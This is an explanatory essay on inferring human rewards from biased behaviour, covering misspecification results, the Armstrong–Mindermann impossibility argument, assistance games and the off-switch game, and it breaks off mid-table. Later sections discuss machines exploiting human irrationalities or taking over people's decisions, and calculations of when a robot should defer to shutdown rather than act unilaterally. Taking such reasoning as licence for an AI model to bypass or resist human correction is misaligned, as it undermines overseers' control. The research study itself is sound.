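A person plans to eat at a café but, within three steps of a doughnut shop, changes their mind and goes in there instead. The usual exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because it keeps the ratio between the values of the two places the same along the whole road.

Suppose a learner assumes a softmax expert with β = 1 and no discounting. It considers two rewards equally likely: 12 for the café and 8 for the doughnut, or the other way round. The model predicts that, at the shop door, someone who prefers the café will go in 1.8 per cent of the time and someone who prefers the doughnut 98.2 per cent of the time. One visit therefore multiplies the odds that the person prefers doughnuts by 55, and three visits by about 160,000.

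If the learner's model of the expert included hyperbolic discounting, it would predict that both kinds of people go in almost every time, so one visit would multiply the odds by only 1.02.

Procrastination causes the same problem. Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), simulate a woman, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumes rational choices plus noise assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task, while a learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns this a high probability.

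Accurate predictions don't rule out such errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys boring work correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. A learner that has identified the goal but makes a few small mistakes about the person's plan could predict less accurately.

### Building the bias into the model

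Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, include temptation and false beliefs in the behavioural model. Their learner jointly infers the person's reward, beliefs, discount strength, noise level and type of planning. A "naive" planner doesn't foresee giving in to temptation, while a "sophisticated" planner does and may take a longer route to avoid a doughnut shop.

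The learner was given three walks by the same simulated person, who ate doughnuts twice and took a detour to a vegetarian café once. When its model of the person included time-inconsistent planning, the learner put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59. Without such planning in the model, it inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

When 50 people judged the same walks, 54 per cent said the walker preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 points, this is hardly distinguishable from an even split, but it does show that people don't simply assume that someone prefers whatever they choose most often. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations for single walks, knowing that the walker had chosen the café before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.

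A person's false beliefs can also mislead a learner. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. Evans and colleagues' learner allows for both explanations, but it can consider only the biases and beliefs that its designers included. Their experiments also compare the learner with human judges, who may be wrong about what people want.

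### Options the person never noticed

A learner can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet. The purchase doesn't show which packet the shopper prefers, but a learner that assumes the shopper compared them will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

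The learner applies the softmax rule to the options it thinks the person had, so a wrong set of options changes how probable the person's choice looks under each reward. Freedman and colleagues tested this in four simulated grids containing lava, where each person demonstrated the best route among the options available to them. The researchers generated 24 cases for each kind of error and measured regret, the reward that an agent loses by following one policy instead of a better one. They compared each agent with one whose learner knew the real options:

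| The learner's assumed options | Best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Include extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leave some out and include extras | Yes | −0.001 |
| Include extra options | No | 0.23 |
| Leave some out and include extras | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most errors did no harm, but the largest regret in the last row was 24.7. Large regret can occur when the person's choice is the worst of the options the learner considers. For example, a person with only two bad routes takes the one with slightly less lava. If the learner's model wrongly includes shorter routes with less lava, it infers that the person likes lava and long walks, when the person actually dislikes both.

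Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This makes the worst case less likely, but it wouldn't help in the peanut example, where the extra option misleads the learner. They also drew most of the option sets at random, so their averages don't show how often real people overlook options.

### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

In the doughnut example, the better model lets us avoid a wrong conclusion, but we learn almost nothing from the visit. Some biases are much more informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who were, for instance, short-sighted, overoptimistic or too confident that they could control random events. They used simulations because nobody can look up a real person's reward to check whether it was inferred correctly.

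The first test used 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible rewards. When the learner knew the expert's exact bias, every type of bias but one made the expert's behaviour more informative about the reward than perfect choices were, for at least one strength of the bias. The exception was a bias based on how people perceive gains and losses.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a driver could merge between two cars or overtake by going off the road. The driver had one of four rewards, which differed in how much speed mattered. This table shows how well the learner did for drivers who planned different distances ahead. The middle column converts the researchers' scores into the typical probability that the learner gave to the true reward:

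| Steps the driver planned ahead | Probability of the true reward | Similarity of a single best estimate to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

Guessing among four rewards would also give 25 per cent. The most far-sighted drivers merged regardless of their reward, so the learner could not infer which reward they had. Short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preference.

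This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When the learner treated biased people as noisily rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its estimate before any data. In the doughnut example, one visit lowers the probability the learner assigns to the true reward from 50 to 1.8 per cent.

However, an imperfect model of the expert can still help. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed softmax choices. Even a learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another did better than one that ignored short-sightedness.

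### Which errors a model tolerates

These experiments each cover a few chosen biases. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate, assuming unlimited data. They ask whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order:

| Assumed model | Learner still gets the best policies if | Learner still gets the whole ranking if |
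|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
| Softmax with the ordinary Q-function | The expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | The only error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The only error is in the weight on entropy |

A learner that assumes the softmax rule can still find the best policies when the expert doesn't follow that rule, as long as the expert chooses the best action most often. In the three-state world, an expert might go right 51 per cent of the time in A, 99 per cent in B and 60 per cent in C, which doesn't match the softmax rule for the true reward. The learner would misjudge how much reward each mistake loses, but would still find that going right is best everywhere. This guarantee doesn't cover the person at the doughnut shop, who makes the worse choice more often.

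Two rewards with slightly different rankings fail this test just as badly as two opposite ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how far apart two rewards are. They use a distance called STARC, which takes three steps:

1. For each reward, find the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action.
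2. Divide each result by its length, so that multiplying a reward by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

For the three-state world, the distances from "1 for each step in C" are:

| Other reward | STARC distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with a potential of 10 on B | 0 |
| −1 for each step in A | 0.32 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.5 |
| −1 for each step in C | 1 |

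A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The distance also limits regret. If an agent switches to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high, the loss in true reward is at most

U × (true value of the best policy − true value of the worst) × distance

where U is a constant. There is a matching lower bound, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

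Skalse and Abate call a model ε-robust to a particular kind of real behaviour if the learned reward is always within ε of the true one. The learned reward must also be within ε when the model is correct, and the model must be able to explain everything the expert might do. They prove that a softmax or causal-entropy model is ε-robust exactly when, for every reward R, a real expert with that reward behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of R.

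### Why tiny errors can matter

This condition is hard to satisfy. The learner's estimate of the expert's policy may be slightly wrong, perhaps because it has seen only a limited number of choices. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, an expert that gets 0.01 for each step in C goes right in B 50.4 per cent of the time, while one that gets −0.01 does so 49.8 per cent of the time. The two rewards are at the maximum distance of 1, but an error of less than one percentage point in the estimate could make the learner confuse them.

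Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because adding a large potential to either reward doesn't change the behaviour. A behavioural model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, which is true of both noisy models. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner considers every reward of some fixed size, no continuous model guarantees a distance below 1, however small the errors in the policy are.

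The next theorem applies to any model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, including all three in the table. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one, and actions have some effect on what happens next, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible.

Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.89. The learner may add a potential of 1,000 on B, since this has no effect at 0.89. Going from A to B then adds 890 to the reward, and leaving B subtracts 1,000. At 0.9, the later penalty is discounted to 900, so the trip through B loses 10. This outweighs the gain of about 8 in C, so an agent that plans with the expert's real discount factor would stay in A forever.

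A third theorem gives the same limit of 0.5 for any error in the dynamics. It covers models whose predictions depend only on the average reward of each action. Skalse and Abate's example is a slippery grid where an agent that steps right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward could give 1 for each of these moves. Another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. A learner that watches an expert on the slippery grid can't tell these rewards apart. But on a grid where every step is straight, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

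These theorems rule out guarantees that hold for every possible reward, and a single strange reward is enough to break such a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards may remove the counterexamples. For instance, if only one move in the task has a reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are best. But such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

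### When small errors stay small

With a restricted reward, the three-state world looks much safer. Suppose the expert follows the softmax rule with a discount factor of 0.9 and gets 1 for each step in C. If the learner considers only rewards that depend on the state, it will infer these values, measured relative to A:

| Discount factor the learner assumes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
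| 0.89 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.24 |

The error in the reward now grows gradually with the error in the model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that this happens under certain conditions. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and assume that unlimited ambiguity isn't a problem, so that one θ fits best. Their bound is

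E[‖θ_learned − θ_true‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(real policy ‖ assumed policy)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the states the person visits. It is zero when the policies agree.

The number c comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this condition. They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in a model with continuous actions can cause a very large error in the reward when the condition doesn't hold. Their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner recorded. They consider this coincidence unlikely in practice.

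In simulations, researchers varied the strength of several biases in three grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Small differences between the real and assumed policies led to small errors in the inferred reward.

They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the landing pad's position from this policy's behaviour. Its model of the player at first assumed near-perfect play, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation policy. As the model came closer to the players' behaviour, the estimate of the pad's position improved.

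This test is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer. The improved model was also the policy that had produced the data, so the result shows what a better model would achieve but not how to get one. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined and that ordinary distance between rewards can mislead. By that measure, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for being in C are almost the same, although they rank policies in opposite orders. But ordinary distance is a sensible measure for the position of a landing pad.

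### Learning the biases from data

If researchers can't list every human bias, an algorithm might be able to learn the biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They used demonstrations from many similar tasks, assuming that the rewards differ between tasks but the person plans the same way in each. Their method uses a neural network to model how the person plans, and learns this model and the reward in separate steps.

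The method gained very little over assuming softmax choices. According to Chan and colleagues, Shah's team attributed this to the network, which was brittle compared with an exact planner. An error in the network's planning can distort the reward in the same way as a wrong assumption about the person. When Chan and colleagues gave their own learner exact models of the biases, the gain was large, so the network's poor result doesn't mean that biases are unimportant.

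Hong and colleagues also conclude from the study that biases are hard to learn without some prior knowledge of them. This difficulty isn't limited to neural networks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations can't reliably separate a person's reward from their biases.

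## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

A learner without a list of human biases could try to infer a person's biases and reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two. This holds even if the learner knows the environment's dynamics and what the person would do in every state.

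They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward into a policy, and contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. The learner sees only the policy π that the two produce together:

p(R) = π

A pair that satisfies this equation is compatible with the person's behaviour. Knowing π is a little like knowing that two numbers add up to 10. The first could be any number, as long as the second makes up the difference.

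Every reward also belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner that returns π for every reward forms a compatible pair with each one. In the three-state world, a person with this planner would always go right, whether they loved being in C or hated it.

If the learner knows how an expert chooses, it can often determine the reward by watching the expert in a second environment. Without that knowledge, the second environment doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward fits the behaviour in both. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's view that we can't conclude how things ought to be from how they are without a further assumption.

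### What a wrong reward can cost

Suppose someone in the three-state world gets 1 for each step in C and −1 for each step in A. Starting from B, always going right is worth 9 and always going left is worth −9, so the worst policy has a regret of 18. If the person's rewards are reversed, always going right is the worst policy.

A machine that can't tell which reward is true could toss a coin to choose which end to head for. Its average regret would be 9 under either reward. No policy can do better under both, because its regrets under the two rewards always add up to 18.

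Armstrong and Mindermann take the general bound on regret from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible in that environment. Since every reward is compatible with the person's behaviour, the learner can't rule that reward out. The bound describes the worst case but doesn't give its probability. To estimate that, the learner needs some reason to consider one pair more probable than another.

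### Explanations that fit anyone

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs, which they call degenerate, that are compatible with any policy:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always returns π | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else |

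The last pair is the exact reverse of the one above it, and any pair can be reversed this way. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel.

Chess shows how such explanations compete with ordinary ones. In the comments on his post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong asks whether a chess program that protects its bishops is trying to keep them, or is trying to win and overvalues bishops. The same question arises for a human player. Suppose Maria could force checkmate by giving up a bishop, but she keeps the bishop and loses the game:

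| What Maria wants | How she chooses her moves | What a machine with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Well, except that she overvalues bishops | Give up the bishop and win |
| To keep her bishop | Perfectly | Keep the bishop, even if it loses |
| To lose | Perfectly | Lose |
| Nothing | By habit | Make any move |
| To make the moves she makes | By taking the best move for her | Repeat her moves |
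| To avoid the moves she makes | By taking the worst move for her | Make any other move |
| To lose | As if she wanted to win, while overvaluing bishops | Lose |

More games would rule out some of these explanations. If Maria usually wins, she isn't a perfect player who wants to lose. If she gives up a bishop whenever checkmate is one move away, she doesn't always put her bishops above winning. But she could still be a perfect player who wants to keep her bishops except when checkmate is one move away. No record of games could rule out that she plays by habit, that she is trying to make exactly the moves she makes, or that she is trying to avoid those moves and failing. Any record that fits a player who wants to win but overvalues bishops fits the reverse explanation in the last row equally well.

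Most chess players would immediately choose the first explanation, and they would probably be right. But they would be relying on what they already believe about people who play chess, because the games alone can't rule out all the other explanations.

### Why a preference for simplicity may not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Their argument has four steps:

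1. Any compatible pair gives us the policy, since we only have to run the planner on the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs.
4. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so a sensible pair and its reverse are about equally complex.

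The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a million characters, though it would be useful only to someone who already knew the sensible pair. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can perform basic steps such as changing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. Ordinary programming languages qualify, although nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

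Small differences in length can still matter. Under a common form of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if the two minus signs took 10 bits, the reversed pair would be about 1,000 times less probable than the original. But which pair is shorter also depends on the language. If its built-in search finds the smallest number instead of the largest, the reversed pair may be shorter.

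Counting a program's running time as well as its length penalises the pair that rewards Maria for making her own moves. To find the move that earns a point, its planner has to compute Maria's choice again for every legal move. But this doesn't penalise a planner that ignores the reward, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest.

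### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Occam's razor could still find the sensible pair if that pair were the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't. They argue that a sensible pair, unlike the degenerate ones, has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. For instance, it has to specify that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

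They also argue that people disagree about what is rational, so a sensible pair must include many choices that behaviour doesn't settle. They cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 experiment, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate desires from errors.

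Critics reply that even a very complex explanation can be the simplest one available. If brains produce behaviour by pursuing goals imperfectly, the shortest program for Maria's policy might be her real planner combined with her real reward. The degenerate pairs would then require slightly longer programs, because a program has to produce the policy before it can build them.

The critics also compare the problem with physics, which explains events by laws and starting conditions. A degenerate theory could put the whole history of the universe into the laws and leave the starting conditions empty. The true laws and starting conditions are complex too, and people have searched for them for centuries, yet few scientists conclude that simplicity can't help find them.

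*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that we can use either of two physical theories if they make identical predictions, but two rewards that fit the same behaviour can require a machine to do opposite things. The critics can answer that physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and a theory that merely lists events would get this wrong. But physicists can often create those conditions and observe the result, whereas we could know what Maria would do in every possible game and still not know what she wants.

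The critics have found a real gap, because nobody has shown that the sensible pair is more complex than the policy. But it is also unknown whether the shortest program for a human policy contains anything like a reward. That program may have many interacting parts, and people would still have to decide which parts a machine should serve and which it should correct.

### Milk or dark chocolate

The rival explanations can be ordinary. In *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, Armstrong imagines someone bidding for chocolate at an auction where the best bid is exactly what the chocolate is worth to the bidder. The auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0 before each sale, and calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour". The bidder bids €50 for milk chocolate after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate, the bids are €40 and €20.

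Suppose the person values their favourite chocolate at €40 and the other at €30, and each bias or extra pleasure changes a bid by €10. Then all of these explanations predict the bids exactly:

| Favourite | Effect of the number | Effect of "sweet" and "sour" |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | A bias | None |
| Milk | The person enjoys naming a price close to it | None |
| Dark | A bias | A bias |
| Dark | The person enjoys naming a price close to it | A bias |

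Armstrong adds two more explanations, in which the words change how much the person really enjoys the chocolate. Picking one of the six takes log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits of information that the bids don't contain.

An experiment could let the bidder choose the number. Someone who enjoys naming a price close to it would choose 0, to pay less. Someone who knows about their bias might choose the price they already meant to bid. That choice would suggest a bias, but it would also fit a bidder who enjoys naming their own valuation when asked for a number. Armstrong argues that this second explanation sounds contrived only because we already assume a great deal about people, for example that they want more money and are fairly good at getting it.

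### Perfect data and an unsolved problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues for a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then trying to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy version because it removes all the difficulties of collecting data, but he thinks it is still wide open.

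A perfectly accurate model of Maria would play exactly as she does and lose from the same winning positions, so the usual way to improve a model, making its predictions more accurate, would not make it play better than she does. To play better on her behalf, a machine has to identify which of her moves to discard. The model of her errors provides that information, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair".

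We can't tell whether an error model is right from how accurately it predicts behaviour, because different ways of dividing behaviour into aims and errors make the same predictions. Christiano expects that writing down how people fall short of their aims would be no easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He also doesn't expect it to help to ask what the brain is optimised for, because the answer is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what most people mean by their values.

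Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing cities, running companies or setting policy. In chess, we could tell the machine to win. But nobody can state in a sentence what a good city is, and a planner's past decisions reflect both the planner's goals and the planner's mistakes.

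### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which favour one compatible pair over another even though both predict the same behaviour. Observing that behaviour therefore cannot confirm or refute such an assumption. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong says these assumptions partly define a person's reward rather than help discover it.

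Inverse reinforcement learning has always relied on such assumptions, including that the expert is perfect or follows the softmax rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) try to make such an assumption more accurate by influencing people to express their preferences in ways that fit the learner's model.

A normative assumption can be much simpler than the reward it picks out. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short program that searches an agent's code for one component that scores histories and another that uses those scores to choose actions. If it finds both, it returns the first as the agent's reward, however complex that component is. The program would find nothing in a human brain, but Armstrong hopes that a longer one, with assumptions about how people work, could identify a human's reward.

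One commenter on *Reward learning summary* proposes favouring planners that would do well on a randomly chosen reward function. This would penalise a planner that ignores its reward, and even more so one that minimises it. But a perfect planner would score highest, and a learner that assumed one would treat every mistake as something the person wanted. The learner would therefore need another assumption about how far people fall short of perfection.

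### Asking people

Regret seems to be good evidence of what someone wanted. Armstrong imagines a person who receives a sword or a phone at random and expresses regret only when they get the phone. If we assume that expressed regret is sincere, the person prefers the sword. It is still possible that the person is completely irrational, wants the sword, tries to lie about it and fails.

If the person also takes steps to get the sword, that explanation must become more complicated, because it now requires that the person succeeds at getting things and fails only at lying. The ordinary explanation can then be the simpler one. So Occam's razor may become useful once a learner starts from a normative assumption.

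However, people also express regret, or hide it, out of politeness. A commenter adds that someone might regret every choice they make, in which case we could learn nothing from the regret. Asking people whether their regret was sincere produces more statements that may be insincere. In a second post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong makes the same objection to training a machine on a collection of labelled lies, since the labels are also human statements.

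What people say can still help if it is distorted differently from what they do. A commenter on Armstrong's later post *Learning human preferences* suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people tend to favour the present more in their actions than in the preferences they state. A learner could attribute such differences to bias and whatever the two share to preference. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* similarly suggests assuming that words and actions should mostly agree, with rules for when they don't. But some biases affect both words and actions. A person with a racial prejudice, for example, might act on it and approve of doing so.

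### Shared judgements about mistakes

People judge all the time whether others are making mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong imagines a seller changing what someone will pay for an item by mentioning a random number, by insulting or complimenting the buyer in private, or by doing the same in front of the whole world. He regards the effect of the number as a bias, the effect of the public remark as perfectly rational, and the effect of the private one as somewhere in between. The buyer's behaviour could be the same in all three cases, so the judgement depends on what we think ought to matter to a buyer.

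Even the standard tests of irrationality rely on such judgements. Economists often show that a pattern of choices is irrational by describing a series of trades in which someone who chose that way would pay repeatedly and end up where they started. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that a person who enjoyed the trades would be paying for entertainment.

A machine might learn these judgements from a few labelled examples, combined with everything people have written about psychology. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic outcome. In the optimistic one, the examples show the machine roughly what a preference is, so it can interpret psychology papers and novels as evidence about preferences. In the pessimistic one, the machine's categories match ours on the examples but fail elsewhere, because human biases and preferences use much of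 the same machinery in the brain. Without a good idea of what a preference is, the machine would treat a psychology paper as just another piece of human behaviour. Armstrong doesn't claim to know which outcome is more likely.

People face the same theoretical problem when they infer each other's goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests that we understand others by simulating them with our own brains, which are similar to theirs. This would explain why we find it harder to infer the goals of people whose brains work in unusual ways. It would also mean that a machine built very differently from a brain can't use the same shortcut.

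### Looking inside the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show what data about the brain could add. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards. He has been betting as if he does, and Alice calls his bet. Her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't hold the pair, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold it.

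If we could see how Alice reached her decision, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards, which represents Bob and which represents winning. This might be easy for a computer program with clearly named variables, but for a brain it requires a theory of what the parts represent, and a wrong theory could reverse the conclusion.

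### Objections to looking for a single reward

A commenter on Armstrong's post about regret objects that calling these assumptions part of the definition of a person's reward takes a side in moral philosophy. If there are facts about what is good for someone, an assumption about their reward can be wrong even if no observation of their behaviour would reveal the error. Armstrong instead compares preferences to a stance that an observer takes towards an agent. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* develops this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we predict people and chess programs by treating them as rational agents with goals.

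*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that people approximately maximise anything, that a reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately describe their values. Some values may not be comparable on a single scale, and people may form a preference only when asked for one. If so, a learner that explains behaviour as pursuit of a reward plus errors will count some unresolved conflicts between values as mistakes.

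Successfully separating what people want from their mistakes would also carry risks. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a machine that learns people's irrationalities can use them to exploit people. Even a machine that served the right reward would have a reason to interfere with people's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person plans badly, a machine can increase that person's reward by taking over their decisions, because the planner and reward model does not represent the value of deciding for oneself.

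## Machines that stay uncertain about what people want

Behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make, so any reward a machine infers may be wrong. Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that allow for this. Such a machine would aim only to satisfy people's wishes, but it would start out uncertain what those wishes are and keep learning about them while it works. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), Russell argued in 2019 that this approach could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI.

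### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) turned the idea into a mathematical game. It began with two flaws in the simpler plan of having a robot infer a person's reward and adopt it. First, a robot that adopted the reward of someone who wants coffee would want coffee for itself. Second, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would also do things like show it where the spare beans are.

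An assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same environment. It differs from an ordinary Markov decision process in four ways:

- each player has a set of actions, and the dynamics P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) depend on what both players do
- both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
- only the human knows the parameter θ, which describes what the human wants
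- both players know a prior P₀ over the starting state and θ

The best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted reward. Because the human and the robot share this reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so neither teaching nor learning needs a separate reward.

### Why the best demonstration is a lesson

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

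Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning concludes only that θ is below 0.5, which makes it 0.25 on average, and produces 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and produces 50 of each:

| The human makes | Human's items are worth | The robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
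|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better-informed choice. Making one of each is the better lesson whenever 51 exceeds both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which happens when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. An expert working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

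The researchers also simulated a robot learning which parts of a grid were valuable. An expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstration designed to teach visited both valuable areas. Across 500 random reward functions, robots lost less reward after these lessons than after watching an expert. But the simulated human was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* points out that people may find it harder to teach a robot optimally than to do the task well.

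A robot can also be wrong about whether a person is teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a human and robot always do better when the human is teaching and the robot assumes they aren't than when the human isn't teaching and the robot assumes they are. This seems to favour robots that don't assume they are being taught.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a reason to prefer the opposite. In its example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks and have already stacked two. A third block at the side fits both shapes, while a third block on top fits only an L. The human wants the other shape, but the robot initially gives it a 30 per cent probability. If the human puts a block at the side, a robot that does not expect the human to teach it raises that probability to at most 46 per cent and completes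 the L. Putting the block on top would rule out the other shape, so the human cannot stop the robot from building the wrong one.

A robot that expects the person to be teaching it infers that someone who wanted the L would have put the block on top, to leave no doubt. It therefore takes the block at the side as a request for the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in games where each goal has an action that can single it out. They argue that this reasoning makes a robot easier to correct even if its model of the human is inaccurate.

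### The off switch

The strongest claim for uncertain machines is that they would let people switch them off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot with three options. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot's action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −12 to the human. Acting at once is worth 5 − 6 = −1 on average. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is worth 10, so deferring is worth 5 on average. A human who errs a fifth of the time allows 80 per cent of the good actions and 20 per cent of the bad ones, so deferring is worth 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. If the human errs half the time, deferring is worth 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, and the robot would do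 better to switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The result changes as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Defer, human never errs | Defer, human errs a fifth of the time | Defer, human errs half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 5 | 2.8 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 6.96 | 3.9 |
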